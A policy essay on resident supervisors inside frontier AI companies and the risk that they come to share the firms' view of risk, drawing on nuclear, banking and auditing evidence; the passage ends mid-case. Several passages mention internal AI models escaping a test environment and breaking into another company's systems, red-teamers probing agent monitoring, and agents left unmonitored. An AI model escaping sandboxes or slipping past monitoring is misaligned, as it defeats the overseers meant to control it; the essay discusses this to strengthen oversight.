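# Preventing Cognitive Capture of Resident Technical Supervisors Inside AI Companies

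## What would a resident supervisor do inside an AI company?

A resident supervisor oversees a company from a regular workplace on its premises but answers to a government agency or an independent organisation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept resident supervisors at nuclear power plants since 1978, and American banking regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks. In 2025 and 2026, several writers on AI policy proposed something similar for frontier AI companies, the handful of firms (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others) that build the most capable AI systems. Much of what could go wrong at these firms would happen internally, while they train a model or use it in their own research, often well before the public sees a product. A supervisor on site might notice such problems, but after years there may also come to see risk as the company's staff do,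 without any bribe or job offer. This is called cognitive capture.

### Information rights and discretion

In regulation, "supervision" has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech. Peter Wills's definition in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* has two parts. Supervisors have a right to private information. Without opening a formal investigation, they may read internal documents, sit in on meetings, interview employees at any level and ask for more data. They also have discretion over how to act on what they learn, and might offer informal advice, demand a change in practice, delay a product launch or move to enforcement.

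Michael Bennett, who extended Wills's argument in an essay on "dedicated continuous supervision", points out that the two parts depend on each other. A person who may ask for anything has to decide what to ask for, so broad information rights already involve judgement. And supervisors who cannot threaten a deeper investigation or a penalty have little leverage when a company stalls. Bennett worries that they would become "well-informed spectators to a catastrophic failure".

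Suppose a law requires AI companies to test each new model for dangerous biological knowledge and file the results. An auditor comes once a year and checks that the company ran the tests and filed the results correctly. A resident supervisor can ask why the company chose those tests, read what its engineers wrote to one another about the results, and request a harder test next week. Wills thinks resident supervision suits a field where regulators know less than the firms and a rule may be out of date soon after a legislature passes it. Regulators can learn which rigid requirements are worth having before they impose them.

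Wills acknowledges that supervision has drawbacks. Discretion is in tension with the rule of law, companies may not know what will satisfy a supervisor, an overzealous supervisor could block useful products, and a supervisor's files would attract hackers. In the longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills would therefore allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation can do the job, where the aim matters more than the risks of giving public servants so much discretion, and where supervision could achieve that aim. Wills concludes that frontier AI meets these conditions.

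Supervisors mostly examine how the firm handles its own risks. Bennett's model is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its examiners assess whether a bank has sound processes for finding and managing its risks, but leave the bank responsible for the risks themselves. They examine the underlying data when a question is especially important or the bank's account seems inadequate. An AI supervisor would likewise begin with the company's safety procedures, and therefore with the company's own description of what is dangerous.

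### Continuous, dedicated, resident

The picture of an inspector at a desk in the company's office runs together several choices that a government could make separately.

One is the continuous flow of information. Large US banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and some regulators run software over live data. Regular meetings cover what the reports leave out. Bennett, drawing on work by Thomas Eisenbach and colleagues about the Federal Reserve, gives "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" as a typical question in these meetings. Supervisors also occasionally examine a single topic in depth.

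Another choice is how much staff time to dedicate to one firm. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies, and those people worked on no other bank. They could get to know their bank's peculiarities and key personnel in a way that a travelling inspector could not.

Stationing supervisors on site is a further step, and not all regulators take it. Nuclear inspectors have offices at the plant and typically live nearby. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US banking regulator, maintains a continuous on-site presence at banks with assets above $500 billion (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). By law, American slaughterhouses may not slaughter an animal for human food unless a federal inspector is present. UK bank supervisors, by contrast, are mostly not based in the banks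 they oversee.

### The daily work

The nuclear programme has run for decades and shows what the job looks like once it is routine. Each US plant has at least two resident inspectors, and the NRC has about 150 in all, including some at fuel factories and reactor construction sites. On an ordinary day, an inspector visits the control room, reads the operators' logbook and watches them run the plant. Inspectors also walk through parts of the site, watch crews test or repair important equipment, and ask employees whether anything worries them. They review the plant's records of known problems, called corrective action documents, to see whether the fixes were adequate. Some inspections take place at night or on weekends. When inspectors find something that matters for safety, they promptly tell the plant's operators and NRC managers, and the agency considers enforcement if the problem is serious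 enough. After an incident, the resident gives the agency its first assessment.

At an AI company, the closest equivalent to the control-room logbook would be the record of what the company's AI agents have been doing. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own, such as writing code or running experiments, and the companies increasingly rely on them in their own research. A resident could read these logs, check which ones the company's monitoring software had flagged, and find out whether a person had looked at the flags. Charnock and colleagues would also let evaluators attack the safeguards, for instance by instructing a capable model to try to break out of the closed environment it runs in.

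People are as important a source as systems. The engineers who operate a safety system know things about it that nobody has written down, so Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to interview them, watch them demonstrate procedures, read internal messaging channels such as Slack, and attend the meetings where managers decide whether to deploy a model or how to respond to an incident. In those meetings, evaluators can see whether the company follows its written process. Documents such as incident reports provide another check, because they may show that a safeguard failed in a way its official assessment did not cover. Bennett also lists sources, including a model's written-out reasoning, logs of its outputs with customers' identities removed, and versions of the model that do not refuse harmful requests. If a company reported a surprisingly good result on a safety evaluation, Bennett's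 supervisor could try to repeat it.

A few people have already done a little of this work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent one staff member to Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026 to look for ways around part of the company's monitoring of its own agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluator found several vulnerabilities unknown to the company, and METR described one of them as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, visited OpenAI after internal models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The visit grew from two planned days to six because the evaluators had further questions and wanted a fuller set of transcripts. They still could not query the model involved, and they had so much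 material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Neither visit made anyone a resident, but longer stays are now expected. Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) that Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent access. The evaluator Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work within OpenAI for four months.

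Unlike an AI resident, a nuclear inspector has agreed procedures and an agreed measure of danger, the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor's core. Bankers and their examiners have comparable measures of possible loss. Bennett concedes that frontier AI has no consensus on how to measure whether a model is safe, and takes this as a reason to prefer flexible supervision to fixed rules. That seems right, but it also leaves the AI resident with much more to decide by personal judgement and fewer outside standards to check that judgement against.

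### Who employs the resident, and with what powers

The published proposals agree on much of the supervisors' daily work but disagree about who should employ them. Wills wants them to be public servants. A statute would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors would start by receiving regular reports from the company, then move on to making specific requests and observing meetings. At first they might do little more than spread good safety practice from one developer to another. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a deployment, order changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

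Bennett's supervisors would work for the state as well, and Bennett asks whether a state could afford them. Teams that follow one firm all year are expensive, so Bennett finds the full arrangement only in nuclear power and finance, where accidents are very damaging and there are few firms. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants and, by Bennett's count, only three to six frontier AI companies. Fees on the companies could pay for the supervision, as they commonly do in finance.

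In a 2026 essay, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, proposes that an independent evaluator, rather than the government, keep a small group inside each company at all times. Its members would follow the staff's Slack channels, eat in the cafeteria, "sniff around logs" and ask executives for interviews. Leicht argues that the US government lacks the expertise, and that because several departments are fighting over who will run AI policy, skills built up in one could go to waste if another wins. Leicht also thinks company staff would stop talking in a Slack channel if intelligence-agency experts joined it, whereas people from the evaluator METR already know the company's language and can tell a joke from a serious remark. Leicht further objects on political grounds that permanent access of this kind is too intrusive for a government to exercise directly, and wants a layer of separation between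 officials and the firms.

Leicht's evaluators would have almost no authority. They would investigate, assess and report, with a direct line to someone in government who could intervene. The government would decide separately whether to order the company to do anything. Charnock and colleagues also rely on independent evaluators, but their arrangement would begin with a contract with the company. These evaluators would have the same access as employees doing similar work and would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. They would take serious unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government body if that failed. Neither arrangement quite meets Wills's strict definition of supervision, because the evaluators have rights to information and much of the discretion over what to examine, but others hold the power to compel the company.

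AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes the most sweeping access, as a way for the United States and China to trust each other to keep a possible agreement to slow AI development. Under "Whole-Lab Inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to staff communications, work logs, code and records of computing use. They could question employees, inspect hardware by hand and use AI agents to search the company's data for violations. They would mostly check compliance with limits the two governments had already agreed on, which is closer to arms control than to bank supervision, although they would also limit how long AI agents may work unattended. Inspectors from a rival power would presumably be less likely to grow fond of their hosts than to treat them as enemies,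 which would also compromise their objectivity.

### Does anyone need a desk in the building?

The usual case for resident supervisors starts with the fact that companies can game reporting requirements. The more predictable a requirement is, the more easily a company can satisfy its letter and ignore its purpose, while a supervisor who can ask for anything is hard to prepare for. Residents can also act sooner. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator inside the company who already has passwords and signed contracts can start work on an incident the same day. Over time, residents also learn how their particular company works, and Bennett expects some of that expertise to improve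 policy.

These are good arguments, but most of them support broad information rights and a dedicated team, neither of which requires supervisors to be based at the company. Bennett makes the same point and warns against "fetishising" physical presence. Financial examiners can do almost all their work remotely, and Bennett expects AI to resemble finance more than nuclear power, where inspectors examine pumps and valves. Bennett would make an exception for deep examination of a model's internal workings, which would take place at the company's offices so that the model never leaves.

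Charnock and colleagues favor on-site evaluation instead. Remote evaluation often requires a company to send credentials and sensitive access over the internet, which exposes it to weaknesses in the evaluator's security. A copy of the internal systems made for outsiders soon falls behind the real ones, and outsiders have trouble telling whether it was accurate to begin with. Employees may also tell an on-site reviewer things informally that they would never report through a formal channel, sometimes including concerns they have not raised with their own managers. But Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that staff may instead censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to places the evaluators cannot see. Bennett makes a similar point about banks, whose employees are barred from discussing work on private messaging services but can still talk privately in person.

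The security argument looks stronger than the argument from conversation, but it justifies only a locked room with company computers. European Central Bank inspectors get roughly this when they visit a bank, and evaluators could use such a room for a month and leave. Only the argument from conversation requires residence, because the supervisor has to be around long enough, and be familiar enough, for people to talk freely.

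Leicht admits that the rapport that makes evaluators useful inside a company also makes them less likely to be adversarial toward it, and calls the risk of social capture an open problem. Bennett argues that capture is the one common failing of regulation that supervision tends to make worse, because supervisors have so much discretion and exercise much of it in confidence. Even a large team cannot read everything, so it depends on the company's staff to select and explain what matters. A resident who asks every week how the engineers got comfortable with a decision will regularly hear capable colleagues justify their choices. The NRC discourages its inspectors from joining social activities with plant employees and reassigns them after at most seven years.

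## What is cognitive capture, and how does it take hold?

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. His article has become the standard reference for "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase does not appear in it. In the theory that grew out of the article, firms and officials exchange favours. A firm might offer an official a job after government service, or donate to the legislators who oversee an agency, in return for lenient enforcement or rules that keep competitors out.

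In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' new regulator. Olney predicted that the older the commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Historians have often quoted the letter as proof that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reply that it proves only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected to happen. Still, the letter describes how a regulator's outlook can change with age, without any payment.

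In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar James Kwak (2014) tried to explain why American financial regulators repeatedly gave banks what they wanted in the two decades before 2008. For example, they let banks hold less capital against packaged mortgages and let large investment banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. Plenty of regulators later went to work for the industry, but Kwak doubts that self-interest explains everything, because many officials seem to have sincerely believed that free financial markets were good for the public. He calls this "cultural capture". Others call it cognitive capture, and the economist Willem Buiter described officials "internalising, as if by osmosis, the objectives, interests and perception of reality" of the industry they regulate.

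### Identity, status and relationships

Kwak proposes three ways cognitive capture could take hold. Regulators more readily accept a position from people they see as part of their own group, from people they look up to, and from people they know.

The evidence on groups comes largely from experiments. When researchers sort strangers into groups at random or by some trivial attribute, people give more money to members of their own group, trust them more and punish them less. Officers in a Swiss military training programme trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though they had been assigned to platoons at random. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by a team setting up a new consumer protection agency. An executive from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the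 person replied. That person worked for the institution's regulator, which probably had staff permanently on site.

How regulators see their job also affects how they respond to industry arguments. Those who see themselves as stewards of efficient markets will respond differently to an argument for lowering banks' costs than those who see themselves as defenders of the little guy, even though both want ordinary people to be better off. A regulator's view of the job can also help them resist industry influence. People who join the US Environmental Protection Agency usually have strong views about protecting the environment, and Kwak suggests that this helps explain why observers often cite the agency as one that industry has not captured.

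Status can influence people even when it is irrelevant to the matter at hand. In one experiment, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in fact more or less at random. The stars then received better offers in a bargaining game. Kwak also mentions a culture in which people listen to great turtle hunters' opinions on public affairs. Imitating successful people is a sensible shortcut when a question is hard to work out alone, as is true of much of modern finance.

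Relationships influence people through their wish to be well thought of. A study of supermarket cashiers found that they worked faster when fast workers were behind them and could see them, but only if they often shared shifts with those workers. Steve Randy Waldman, a blogger whom the US Treasury invited to a meeting with senior officials, came away with more sympathy for them and admitted he had "been corrupted, a little", although the only material benefit he had received was cookies.

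Kwak expects these influences to be strongest where regulators resemble the people they regulate and know many of them socially, where the industry has prestige and a purpose that regulators can admire, and where the questions are technical and it is unclear who gains from each answer. Several of these conditions clearly apply to frontier AI companies. They also vary between regulatory systems. Jan Broulík applied Kwak's list to competition law, in work summarised by ProMarket, and judged the risk somewhat lower in the European Union than in the United States, partly because fewer people move into European agencies from private practice and the difference in pay and standing is smaller. But competition officials mostly meet a company's outside lawyers and economists rather than its core staff, whom a resident supervisor meets every day.

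The experiments behind Kwak's theory mostly involve strangers, students and small sums of money. They show that the tendencies exist, but give little evidence of how strong they are in a trained official with a legal duty to be impartial.

### How a finding disappears

Kwak explains why a supervisor might favor a firm but does not describe how this could happen over a working week. The steps are fairly easy to reconstruct, and an invented example may help show them.

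Joan has been a resident supervisor at an AI company for fourteen months. The company runs thousands of AI agents, and its monitoring software records what they do. One Monday, Joan goes through the records and discovers that the software recorded nothing from the agents in one research cluster for nine days. Nobody at the company had noticed. She begins to draft a finding that the company left capable agents unmonitored for nine days without knowing it.

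In her first month Joan would have sent this to her agency the same afternoon. Now she has lunch most weeks with Tomas, who runs the monitoring system. He is careful and overworked, and a written finding will make his month worse, so she goes to his desk first. This is reasonable, because he may be able to clear up a misunderstanding, but she would also do it to spare a friend. Psychologists have found that people conform more readily to the expectations of those who are watching them. Tomas will read whatever she writes, and her agency is less likely to notice if she writes nothing.

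Tomas tells her that the agents were working in a sandbox, a closed environment with no internet access, and could not have done much damage. He shows her some of the agents' code, which looks ordinary, but he chose the examples. Joan can't quickly check what he says about the sandbox, because his team would need two days to retrieve the network records that would settle it. His explanation is detailed, and he has always been honest with her. Kwak expects people to rely on their trust in the speaker when they cannot easily judge an argument on its merits.

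At the company, people call an episode like this a "coverage gap", so Joan replaces her own phrase, "unmonitored agents", with theirs. The company aims to record 95% of all agent activity each quarter, and this quarter it recorded 98%, so by that measure nothing went wrong. Joan had wanted to know whether an agent could do something harmful without anyone finding out. She can't learn that from the percentage, since one unrecorded agent might be enough. But she sees the number on a dashboard every morning, and 98% is a good quarter. Carpenter and Moss suggest that cultural capture works by shaping "assumptions, lenses, and vocabularies". Joan has adopted the company's phrase and, with it, the company's standard for what counts as a problem.

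On Thursday she mentions the gap at a safety meeting. A senior researcher, whose papers she read before she got the job, says that the sandbox makes it irrelevant, and several people nod. Joan is not sure, because OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment that same year. But she has no reputation in the field, and asking how this sandbox works would reveal that she doesn't know, so she says nothing. Bank regulators had a similar problem with the statistical models banks used to estimate possible losses. Many could not follow the mathematics, and Kwak notes that famous economists supported the models. Dissent was uncomfortable even for experts. When Raghuram Rajan, one of the world's leading finance scholars, warned a Federal Reserve conference in 2005 that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable, a vice chair of the Federal Reserve and a former Treasury secretary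 both criticised him strongly.

By Friday her draft describes a coverage gap that was within target, affected sandboxed agents, and has since been fixed by the company. It hardly seems worth a form, so she writes "discussed with company, no concern" in her notebook and deletes the draft. When another gap occurs in the spring, she thinks of it as something that happens from time to time.

Nobody has lied to Joan or offered her anything, and she could defend each of her decisions if her manager asked. Her manager has no reason to ask, because a week with a deleted finding looks the same from headquarters as a week when nothing happened. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes a similar process among accountants and calls it "moral seduction". The pressures to slant a conclusion build up gradually, and most professionals never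 notice them. They feel their decisions are justified and that outsiders exaggerate the danger. The paper therefore advises scepticism when auditors vouch for their own independence, and the same presumably applies to residents.

### Was Joan captured?

Other explanations would also fit the deleted draft. Joan might have been hoping for a job at the company, which would make it material capture. A better offer from elsewhere might then have changed her mind. Kwak notes that a purely self-interested regulator will always listen to a higher bid, whereas people who adopt an idea because of who holds it have trouble identifying where their choices came from. Such people are hard to sway with either money or argument. Rules against accepting gifts or taking a job in the industry would do little to protect a supervisor like Joan from capture if she never wanted such a job. Kwak expects cultural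 capture to become more important as bribery gets harder.

But the two can reinforce each other. An official who would like to work in the industry one day will feel less torn if she comes to believe that what helps the industry helps everyone. And when a colleague leaves for a company, the officials who stay have a friend there, whether or not they plan to follow.

Joan might simply have lacked information. Any supervisor depends on the firm for most of what she knows, and firms can exploit this. Kwak mentions Wendy Wagner's work on "information capture", in which interest groups flood an agency with complicated submissions. A supervisor who lacks information may be as sceptical as ever, and if someone gave her network records showing a leak in the sandbox, she would write the finding. A captured supervisor would be more inclined to look for reasons why the leak was harmless, or would not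 have wanted the records at all. But years of having to take explanations on trust probably tend to turn dependence into capture.

It is also possible that Tomas was right. If the sandbox was sound, the gap was minor, and a supervisor who reported it as a grave danger would also have failed to be objective. So agreement with a firm is not by itself evidence of capture. Kwak accepts this even for the financial crisis, because a sensible policy can turn out badly through bad luck and the arguments for deregulation were plausible when regulators accepted them.

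Honest agreement differs from capture in how the supervisor reached it. Joan could ask herself whether she would have accepted the same explanation, with the same evidence, from a company she had never visited, though she might not know the answer. She dropped the finding before anyone had checked the sandbox, so even if Tomas was right, she had no good grounds for believing him. That was poor supervision in any case, and it was also capture if she believed him out of friendship and deference.

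### What would count as proof

Nobody can repeat Joan's fourteen months with less likeable engineers to see what would change. Kwak concedes that in most cases it will be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided what a regulator did, because a belief always has several possible explanations. Psychologists can separate motives in a laboratory, but not in an agency making policy. Two years later, in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) was blunter: "I completely concede the identification problem." He meant the statistical problem of isolating one cause among several, not identification with a group. Regulatory decisions have too many causes, and nobody collects data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

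The same essay offers what Kwak considers a smoking gun. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had investigated a mortgage deal at Goldman Sachs. In a leaked email, the head of the investigating team wrote of "good people who have done one bad thing". James Kidney, an SEC lawyer who wanted to pursue more senior executives, had warned colleagues against adopting the thinking of those behind such deals. But Kwak also allows that the agency might have lost the broader case in court, which would have been an ordinary reason for caution. The emails are therefore good evidence of sympathy, but weaker evidence that it decided the matter.

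Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture far too easily. By their standard, anyone making the diagnosis must first define the public interest specifically enough for critics to show the definition wrong. They must then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry deliberately acted in a way that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the shift. Carpenter and Moss hold cultural capture to the same standard as bribery, and very few cases would meet it. The closest is the American airline regulator that Congress abolished after years of complaints about its cosiness with the airlines, but even there they find the industry's intent and action hard to prove.

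Joan's case would fail their test because Tomas was just being friendly and had no plan to influence her. Kwak acknowledges that cultural capture, as the chapter describes it, does not always meet the book's strict definition of capture.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the diagnosis. Carpenter and Moss worry about critics who see capture everywhere and conclude that governments should abolish the regulation, so it makes sense for them to demand strong evidence before anyone accuses an agency. A government deciding how to run a resident programme has the easier question of whether a loss of objectivity among supervisors is likely and harmful enough to justify precautions, whatever anyone's intentions. Carpenter and Moss's distinction between "weak" and "strong" capture is more useful for this purpose. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation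 but the public is still better off than with none, as when a resident drops one finding in five but reports the other four. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government removed the regulation or replaced it altogether.

### A survey of Dutch supervisors

Since an agency's decisions cannot settle the matter, another approach is to ask supervisors how they see themselves. Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I just cannot get you out of my head*, surveyed staff at the two Dutch financial supervisory agencies. De Nederlandsche Bank, the central bank, where both researchers worked, monitors the health of banks, insurers and pension funds. The Autoriteit Financiële Markten oversees how firms conduct their business. Every employee responsible for supervision received an anonymous questionnaire, and the analysis covers 254 of these employees. On average, they had spent about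 five years in the financial industry before becoming supervisors.

Six survey items measured social identification with the financial sector, or how much supervisors saw belonging to it as part of who they were. They rated statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 3.2, so most did not identify strongly with the sector. Four more items measured identification with the profession of supervisor ("Being a supervisor is an important part of who I am") and averaged 4.5. To measure job performance, the survey asked supervisors how their boss would rate them on statements such as "adequately completes assigned duties". The average was 6.1 out of 7, which may be generous.

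The main results are below. All coefficients are standardised, so a coefficient of 0.18 means that a rise of one standard deviation in one variable goes with a rise of 0.18 standard deviations in the other.

| Relationship | Estimate | Significance or 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Years in industry and identification with the sector | 0.18 | p < 0.01 |
| Identification with the sector and performance | −0.17 | p < 0.05 |
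| Interaction of sector and professional identification | 0.17 | p < 0.01 |
| Indirect effect of industry years on performance, through sector identification | −0.03 | −0.07 to −0.01 |
| The same, for weak professional identity | −0.07 | −0.14 to −0.02 |
| The same, for strong professional identity | −0.01 | −0.04 to 0.02 |

Supervisors who had worked longer in the industry identified with it more, and those who identified with it more reported somewhat worse performance. The link with performance is small. A supervisor one standard deviation higher on sector identification would score about 0.12 points lower on the seven-point performance scale. (The paper's text gives the coefficient for identification and performance as 0.18, omitting the minus sign. The regression table gives −0.17, which also fits the indirect effects.)

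Professional identity made a larger difference. In the model that includes the interaction, the coefficient for sector identification is about −0.37 for people one standard deviation below average on professional identity and about −0.03 for those one standard deviation above. Identifying with the financial sector was therefore associated with worse performance mainly among those who identified only weakly as supervisors. Veltrop and de Haan conclude that agencies should strengthen professional identity, for instance through training courses and professional associations. This idea is attractive because it would not require keeping supervisors away from the firms.

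However, the survey is weaker evidence than its abstract suggests. Each supervisor answered it only once, so it cannot show whether identification with the industry came before poor performance or after it. Supervisors who are doing badly at the agency might start to think fondly of their old industry. Veltrop and de Haan try to address this statistically, using earlier industry jobs as a source of outside variation in identification. This works only if those jobs affect performance solely through identification, but they also give people expertise, which ought to affect performance directly.

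The performance scores are another difficulty, because they are people's own guesses at their boss's opinion. They correlate only weakly (0.17) with the respondents' formal annual ratings, which were also self-reported. The questions asked about completing duties, not about leniency, so Joan could have truthfully reported that she completed hers. The unadjusted correlation between sector identification and performance is also just −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. People who identified with the sector also tended to identify with their profession, which went with better performance, and the negative relationship appears only when the analysis separates the two. The finding about professional identity is somewhat sturdier because it is an interaction. According to the paper, people who answer every question in the same spirit can create a false link between two scales, but not a false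 interaction.

The study measured supervisors' earlier jobs in the industry and their identification with the industry as a whole. Its main gap for resident supervision is that it did not ask how long they had worked inside a particular firm or how they felt about that firm. The closest measure is how many years each person had been a supervisor. Veltrop and de Haan write that this did not affect identification with the industry, and take it as a reason to doubt that rotating staff would help. Yet in their own regressions it did predict identification, with a coefficient of 0.14 (p < 0.05). This does not prove that supervisors identify more with the industry over time, but the survey gives no grounds for saying that they do not.

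### Evidence from auditors

Auditors check whether a company's accounts are accurate, and in some ways they resemble residents more than the Dutch supervisors do. They return to the same client, depend on its managers for explanations, and have to accept or reject its description of itself. They also have an obvious financial motive to favor the client, because it hires and pays them.

Bamber and Iyer (2007), in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, surveyed 252 practising auditors about their attachment to a client. Those who identified more with the client were more likely to go along with its preferred accounting. More experienced auditors and those who identified strongly with their profession were less likely to do so. Bamber and Iyer recognise that auditors cannot do a good audit without becoming familiar with the client, a dilemma that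 any resident programme also faces.

Swedish studies found similar results. Svanberg and Öhman (2015), in *Auditors' identification with their clients*, surveyed 141 auditors outside the four largest firms. The responses supported their prediction that auditors who identified more with a client would be more likely to acquiesce to it. In *Client-identified auditor's initial negotiation tactics*, 152 experienced audit partners imagined negotiating with their largest client, and those who identified more with the client were more likely to open by conceding or compromising. In a survey of 198 auditors, Svanberg, Öhman and Neidermeyer (2017) found that auditors were less objective when they saw the client's leader as "transformational" (roughly, an inspiring leader whom people want to follow). Identification with the client explained only part of this, so an impressive chief executive may also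 affect an auditor's judgement in other ways.

However, Bauer argues in *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience on Auditor Judgments* that a strong professional identity protects auditors only when it is prominent in their minds. If so, an annual training course may not do much for a supervisor who spends every other week among the company's engineers.

Bauer also questioned how long the process takes. *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience on Auditor Judgments* reports two experiments in which the auditors had no history with the client. Those who identified with it more strongly, because they shared its values, still agreed with it more. Years of familiarity may therefore be only one route to capture. A resident who already believes in a company's mission could be partial from the first week.

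Experiments can separate cause from effect, which surveys of auditors like the Dutch one cannot. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment in which 139 auditors at a large American firm read five accounting problems to which the rules gave no clear answer. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for the others (p = 0.037). This modest difference came from a sentence about who the employer was, with no real client and no need to justify an answer to anyone. The participants also had reason to be on their guard, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

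The experiment also tested a possible safeguard. Some auditors had to work out the correct accounting themselves before seeing the company's proposal, while others saw the proposal first. The order made no significant difference. Joan might not have been much safer if she had written down her own view before going to Tomas.

In two further experiments, Moore and colleagues recruited members of the public to play buyers, sellers and their advisers in the sale of a company. Each adviser gave a public valuation on behalf of one side, then gave the researchers a private one, with extra pay for getting close to the judgement of impartial experts. The private valuations still favoured the side the adviser had represented, which suggests that the advisers had come to believe what they were saying. Part of a resident's job is to explain the AI company's reasoning to agency colleagues who have never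 been inside it, although she does not act for the company. If these results carry over, she may become more convinced of that reasoning each time she explains it.

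## Have resident supervisors been captured in practice?

Some resident supervisors have probably been captured, but no inquiry has proved it. Six supervisory failures in banking, nuclear power and aviation left a detailed public record. In four, investigators or critics concluded that overseers had been too deferential or too close to the firm: the New York Fed's supervision of banks before 2008, its team at Goldman Sachs in 2012, and the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of Southwest Airlines and of Boeing. Official reviews of the other two, JPMorgan's "London Whale" losses and the corroded reactor at Davis-Besse, mostly blamed other causes. In all six, cognitive capture is at best an inference, because nobody has shown that a supervisor came to share a firm's view of risk and then decided differently as a result.

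Only some of these overseers were residents. The bank examiners and nuclear inspectors had desks on site. The aviation inspectors worked from a government office assigned to oversee Southwest, and Boeing's own employees did much of the checking at Boeing.

### The New York Fed before the crisis

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest American banks on behalf of the Federal Reserve. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former investment banker, what the New York Fed should learn from the financial crisis. Beim worked with eight senior officials on a report and interviewed dozens of employees. The employees had reason to be frank, because the report was supposed to stay secret. The official commission on the crisis released it in 2011, along with hundreds of other documents.

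The supervisors had noticed risk building up. Beim told the investigative news organisation ProPublica that staff gave long presentations about it, but no meeting ended with a decision to act. He found that examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors, that managers softened findings until everyone could agree on them, and that supervisors "paid excessive deference to banks". Some staff complained that the examiners who managed relations with a bank controlled other examiners' access to it. One manager told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark from his report, and he refused.

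Three weeks is little time to make close friends at a bank. If the manager was right, newcomers were probably learning how to treat the banks from their own colleagues, and even examiners who worked at headquarters could have learned it the same way.

Five years later, Beim (2014), in *Testimony of David O. Beim*, told senators that he had found no evidence of the New York Fed putting the banks' interests ahead of the public's. He had found a great deal of what he called the "weak form" of capture, in which a regulator does not strictly enforce the rules. (This is not the same as Carpenter and Moss's "weak capture".)

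Beim attributes this timidity mostly to factors other than cognitive capture. Examiners get ahead by agreeing with their bosses, and he believes that all bright mid-career regulators have some hope of a job in the industry. Examiners also depend on bankers to explain the business to them. In about 1980, Beim was building up a business at Bankers Trust in swaps, then a new kind of financial contract, and the New York Fed asked to send a team to learn about them. After he had spent several hours explaining, the officials still had only an elementary understanding. Beim argues that a regulator can demand data from a bank but needs the bankers' willing help to understand it, and that a confrontational regulator won't get that help. An examiner could therefore go easy on a bank to keep its bankers talking, while privately thinking the bank reckless.

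He does allow for something closer to cognitive capture. In the ProPublica interview, he attributed some of the deference to a natural wish to stay on good terms with people one sees every day. At the same Senate hearing, printed as the Senate Banking Committee's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* (2015), Senator Sherrod Brown quoted a Fed supervisor as saying of a bank that had been earning four to five billion dollars a quarter that, with so much money coming in, "it is very hard to challenge." Kwak would call this the influence of status. But it is unclear whether the profits convinced the supervisor that the bank was safe or only made it impossible to convince anyone else that it was not.

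Hindsight is another problem. Beim points out that almost nobody saw the crisis coming, and most of the people who missed it had never worked inside a bank. His interviews are good evidence that supervisors were deferential, but much weaker evidence of why they were, or of how much of the crisis bolder supervisors would have caught.

### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

Beim had recommended hiring expert examiners who would speak up. In October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had spent more than 13 years helping banks comply with rules, and placed her inside Goldman Sachs. Michael Silva, the head of the Fed's Goldman team, dismissed her less than seven months later. By then she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made public in 2014.

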